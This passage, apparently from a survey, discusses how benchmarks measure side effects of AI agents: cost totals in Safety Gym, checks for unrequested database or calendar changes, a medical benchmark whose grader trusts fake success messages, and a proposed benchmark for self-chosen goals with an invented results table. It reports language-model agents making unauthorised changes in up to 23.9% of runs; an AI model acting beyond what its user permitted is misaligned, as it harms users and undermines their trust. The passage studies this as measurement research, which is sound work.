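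A total cost can also hide how serious each event was. In the Safety Gym tests described earlier, each step with an unsafe interaction added 1 to the total cost, so a robot that smashed a vase in one step would incur a cost of 1, while one that leaned harmlessly on a forbidden surface for 20 steps would incur 20. Recording each event separately, with the object involved and the damage done, would avoid this problem.

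The choice of test goals can exclude one kind of harm from the measurement. When Hussonnois and colleagues tested whether a controller could use their skills safely, they drew every goal from outside the hazardous areas, so the cost measured only the harm from routes to those goals. An agent that chose its own goals in the same room would sometimes pick a point inside a hazard, and each arrival there would count as both a success and a cost.

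### Unrequested changes in software

Side effects are easier to measure in tests of office software than in tests of robots, because a computer can record every change. Even so, many tests check only whether the requested change is there at the end. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) says its own tests have this limitation, so an agent that creates the right record and then a duplicate still passes. To estimate how often agents make unrequested changes, the researchers counted attempts to write data in tasks that only asked for information. One type of agent did so in 9 of 465 tasks and another in 2 of 466.

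Several benchmarks test directly for unrequested changes. AppWorld (2024), a simulated world of apps, tests the final state and checks for unexpected modifications. *STAGE-Claw* (2026) counts a task as successful only if the agent makes the requested changes and preserves the relevant existing data. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) compares the final database in each of its 507 business cases with a correct version, which exposes duplicate records and changes to unrelated records.

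A comparison of final states can miss damage that the agent later reverses. Suppose somebody asks an agent to cancel one meeting and it cancels the whole series, then notices and restores the others. The final calendar may be correct, but everyone invited has received a string of confusing messages. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) therefore checks every successful change that the agent makes along the way. If $W$ is the set of those changes and $A$ is the set that the user's request permits, the unauthorised changes are

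$$W \setminus A,$$

that is, everything in $W$ that is not in $A$. A program makes this comparison without asking a person or a language model for a judgement.

The benchmark has 201 tasks involving emails, calendars and support tickets. Eleven language models attempted each task once, and they made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of runs. Success rates were a poor guide to this behaviour. DeepSeek V3.2 completed 87.6% of tasks and GPT-5.4 completed 88.1%, but DeepSeek V3.2 made unauthorised changes in 23.9% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%. Newer models have since replaced most of those tested, so the comparison is more useful as evidence about the limits of success rates than about current products.

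*Task Success Is Not Enough* also reports unauthorised changes in 12.8% of successful runs, but about three-quarters of these cases come from 45 tasks where every run counts as successful because there is no goal to satisfy. In those tasks, the request is ambiguous and the agent ought to ask a question before changing anything. On the other 156 tasks, 4.1% of successful runs include unauthorised changes.

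The published numbers also imply that about 36% of failed runs on those 156 tasks included an unauthorised change. One mistake would often explain both the failure and the change. For example, an agent that replies to the wrong email has failed at the task and done something nobody asked for. This fits Burden and colleagues' suggestion that partial competence is dangerous, and it means a benchmark should examine failed runs as well as successful ones.

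People may disagree about what a request permits, so three reviewers who had not worked on the benchmark checked a sample of changes. A clear majority reached a decision in 78 cases and agreed with the program in 72 of them. In some other cases there was no majority. The researchers also tried an instruction that made three of the models confirm changes before making them. It cut unauthorised changes by 52% to 71%, which an ordinary success rate would not have shown, and lowered task completion by 13 to 17 percentage points.

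All these checks depend on the environment accurately reporting what the agent's actions did. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) describes a medical benchmark, MedAgentBench, in which an agent can read simulated patient records but its changes are never saved. The software checks the format of a requested change and reports that the change succeeded, and the grader relies on that message. Comparing the records before and after would show no side effects, whatever changes the agent had requested.

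A more basic difficulty is that the list of permitted changes and the correct final database both come from a user's request, and an agent that picks its own goals has no such request. A researcher could treat every change as unauthorised, which would forbid the agent from doing anything. She could instead write a standing list of permitted changes, but she would then have to anticipate every harmless thing the agent might try.

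### A benchmark for self-chosen goals

None of the benchmarks described here gives separate scores for harmful goals, harmful routes and exploration harm when the agent picks its own goals. A benchmark that did could combine several of their methods. Like AI Safety Gridworlds, it would need to identify damage with a function hidden from the agent, so that the agent could not simply learn to score well on the test.

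The benchmark would log every goal the agent sets itself and report the share that are harmful. After training, a tester would also directly command the agent to pursue harmful goals, because an agent can learn to reach a goal it has never chosen. Each harmful goal should have a harmless partner that requires the same movements, like the paired scenes in *HazardArena*, so that testers can distinguish refusal from lack of skill.

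A benchmark that measures the harm an agent causes on the way to its goal would have to use only harmless goals. It would compare each episode with a copy of the world in which the agent did nothing, and exclude the changes that the goal itself requires, such as the new position of a box. It would also have to keep recording after the agent reaches its goal.

A count of exploration harm would start at the first step of training and include any warm-up period or separate training of a safety policy. It would have to record each broken vase before the simulator resets the room. The total matters more than the average per episode, because an agent that trains longer can do more damage in total even if each episode is safer.

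To avoid counting a practised breakage twice, as a harmful goal and as exploration harm, the benchmark could label each breakage with the goal that the agent was pursuing at the time. Combining the results into one score would bring back the fault of the success rate. The table gives invented results for two agents on the 100 goals:

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| All goals reached | 90 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
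| Harmless goals reached | 90 of 90 | 80 of 90 |
| Harmful goals reached | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Trips to harmless goals that caused damage | 30 | 2 |
| Vases broken during training | 400 | 5 |

Agent B would be the better choice for an owner who approves every goal and wants the agent to break nothing while pursuing it. Agent A would be safer if someone gave it a harmful request, but it would need to train in a simulator and would still break things during ordinary tasks.

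A SafeLife-style comparison could also include a list of all the other changes the agent caused, and a person could check a sample of them for damage the hidden function missed.
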